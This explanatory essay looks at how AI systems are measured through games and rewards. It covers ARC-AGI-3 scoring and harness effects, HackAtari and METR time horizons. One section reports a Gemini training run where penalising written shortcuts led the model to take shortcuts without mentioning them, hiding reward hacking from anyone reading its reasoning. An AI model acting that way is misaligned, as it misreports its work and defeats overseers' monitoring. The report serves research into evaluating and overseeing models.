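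Akke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and others in which earlier open-source models did no worse when the experimenters shuffled the results at random. Those models were therefore not learning from the results. The five newer models did respond to results, but they changed their estimates more than the evidence justified.

These findings may already be out of date. The models in the laboratory study included GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's later models do far better at exploring unfamiliar games.

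### Failing at an easier version of the same game

Before language models, most reinforcement learning agents learned one game at a time. Many eventually beat people at Atari video games, but a high score doesn't show what an agent has learned.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Quentin Delfosse, Jannis Blüml and colleagues created HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games, and tested trained agents on versions that were easier than the originals. The agents' scores fell sharply, while people coped well with the same changes.

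This can happen in Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. An agent can win by watching the opponent instead of the ball. If the opponent then stands still after returning the ball, the game is no harder, but the agent loses its clue and misses. Thomas's rats had similarly found a rule that earned plenty of food but was not the one he had in mind.

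The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because their weights were fixed and they could no longer learn, whereas the people could keep learning as they played. With further training, an agent could probably master the altered game. HackAtari is therefore good evidence that a reward score in one game is a poor measure of understanding, but weaker evidence about how well these agents learn. It also provides little evidence about current language models, which work differently and can use a record of what has just happened.

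### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can learn a new game while playing it. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones, so a shortcut that works on one level is likely to fail on the next.

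ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent almost no sign of success except the start of a new level, whereas the agent in Legg and Hutter's loop receives a reward in every cycle. Random play rarely solves a level, because the designers rejected levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

The score measures how efficiently the agent learns, by counting its actions and comparing them with the number that people needed:

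level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If people needed 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An agent gets only limited extra credit for using fewer actions than people did. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. In a game with five levels, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

Squaring can change the ranking. Suppose one agent finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people, while another matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck. Squaring puts the second agent ahead, although the first would lead without it.

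| Agent | Levels finished | Score with squaring | Score without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow but thorough | 5 of 5 | 25% | 50% |
| Quick but stuck | 3 of 5 | 40% | 40% |

The foundation squares the ratio to separate efficient play from trial and error. That aim is reasonable, but squaring the ratio does not make one of these agents more intelligent than the other.

The foundation says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human benchmark for a level is based only on the number of actions taken by people who completed it, so an agent that scores 100% has matched successful players, who are better than typical ones.

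### From under 1% to 100%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

Part of this rise came from changes in the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI tried keeping that reasoning and summarising older material instead of cutting it off. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

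This is to be expected, because a model with fixed weights can learn during a game only from what stays in its input. If the harness discards the model's conclusions, the model loses much of what it has learned.

ARC Prize now reports results from two setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, using features supplied by the model's developer. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Standard harness scores for three recent models, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one for GPT-6 Astra. The table below compares these scores with each model's highest published score.

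| Model | Standard harness | Highest published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the first column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the second. The ranking therefore depends on the harness, much as the universal intelligence score depends on the reference machine. The Standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows more of what a model can do in practice.

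A harness can also contain its designers' solutions. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying some of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The foundation therefore keeps most of its games private and excludes specially designed harnesses from its official results.

General note-taking methods raise fewer doubts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files, which remain available when its input becomes too long. The agent scored about 76% on a competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor and without training any weights on the test games.

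### Do people still learn new games faster?

In 2026, the AI researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues argued that people still learn unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model. According to NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*, closing this gap may be the truest test of human-level intelligence.

For games like those in ARC-AGI-3, models no longer need more actions than people. ARC Prize reports that, with the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models that could solve the games to still need many more actions than people.

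The model's notes help explain this. It invented a compact notation for the objects in each game, the controls and the steps still to take. In one note, it planned to extend one mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. When a detail changes, an agent that has written down how a game works should cope better than one that has learned to watch the opponent's paddle.

People are still ahead when measured by cost rather than number of actions. A run of GPT-6 Astra on 55 games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed. Most video games also require people to react in real time, whereas ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based. The argument may therefore still hold for fast or very long games, but it no longer holds for unfamiliar games in general.

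It is also hard to say how unfamiliar the games were to the models. The foundation suspects that developers trained models on puzzles like those in its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the puzzles' colours even though its instructions did not include them. The foundation deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. But a model may still have been trained on thousands of similar games, just as a person may have grown up playing them.

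The test can no longer separate the best models, because they cannot score above 100%. Action counts could still separate them, since one model may need a third as many actions as people and another two thirds as many. The foundation notes that its games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, and it does not regard the result as proof of human-level AI. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a successor test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

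### Goals stated in words

Legg and Hutter used rewards because a tester cannot explain a task to a dog. This reason doesn't apply to a language model, which can follow written instructions.

Most experiments that give rewards to language models also rely on words, whereas a rat will press a lever for food without any explanation. In the bandit tasks, the instructions told the models to collect as much reward as possible. Song and colleagues explained the task and labelled each score as a reward. The model can then use the score as information about how well it is doing, but its goal comes from the explanation.

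A one-sentence instruction could therefore completely change a model's reward score without changing its abilities. Suppose a model can tell which actions earn reward and follows its instructions perfectly. On Alexander and Hutter's symmetric measure, it scores well if the tester asks it to collect reward, zero if asked to ignore reward, and strongly negative if asked to collect as many punishments as possible.

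ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of this difficulty by withholding the goal. At launch, the model was told only in its prompt that it was playing a game and should win, and it had to find out what winning involved. This makes sense as a test of exploration, but the tester is then using rewards because explaining the goal would make the task too easy, rather than because the model wouldn't understand the explanation. Rewards remain necessary for comparing a model with an animal, which can't be told the goal in words.

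A language model occupies several positions on Levin's scale of how a system can be influenced. A company that wants shorter answers from its model could change the weights, write a length limit into the model's standing instructions, reward short answers during further training, or explain that customers read the answers on their phones. Writing a sentence usually takes the least effort, which puts the model near a person on the scale.

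Other behaviour is harder to change with words. In the laboratory study, the models' reasoning already favoured exploration, so arguing for it further would probably have added little. A statistical tool that reported the uncertainty of each candidate helped somewhat, but removing the record of past results from the models' input helped most.

Reinforcement learning also fits awkwardly on the scale because it combines rewards, as in animal training, with rewiring. A program outside the model calculates how each weight should change and then changes it. This requires access to every weight, whereas Levin's animal trainer can succeed without knowing anything about neurons.

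### When training changes the wrong behaviour

A system can respond strongly to rewards without changing in the way its trainer intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives an example from a training run of a Gemini model. Developers penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning.

Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the model less likely to write about shortcuts, so someone who read only its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the training was working.

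The model was highly trainable by reward, since changing the penalty changed its behaviour greatly. A test of trainability has to measure the behaviour the trainer wants to change, not just a convenient sign of it. An experimenter can see which way a rat turns in a maze, but the easiest thing to observe in a language model is often its own account of what it did, and training can change that account separately from the action.

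### A scale without rewards

Some of the most widely used measures of current AI do not involve showing the system any rewards. One is the time horizon, measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, if a model completes 80% of tasks that take people an hour, 50% of those that take four hours and 20% of those that take sixteen, its time horizon is four hours.

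The time-horizon scale has some advantages over a reward score: its unit is familiar, it has no fixed maximum, and the tester can simply tell the model what to do. An eight-hour time horizon is also twice a four-hour one in a definite sense, because the tasks take people twice as long. But a long task made up of many easy steps may be less difficult than a short one that depends on a single hard idea.

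The choice of tasks and the required success rate also affect a model's horizon. The horizon is shorter when the required rate is 80% instead of 50%, and two models could swap ranks if one is more consistent than the other. A horizon measured on software tasks may differ from one measured on nursing or plumbing tasks.

Time horizons also measure what a trained model can do, including what it works out during a task, rather than how readily rewards change it. Two models could have the same horizon even if only one of them learned from a score in its input. The scale covers far fewer kinds of system than Legg and Hutter had in mind. It can't be used on rats or cultures of neurons, for example, because they can't read instructions or do software tasks.
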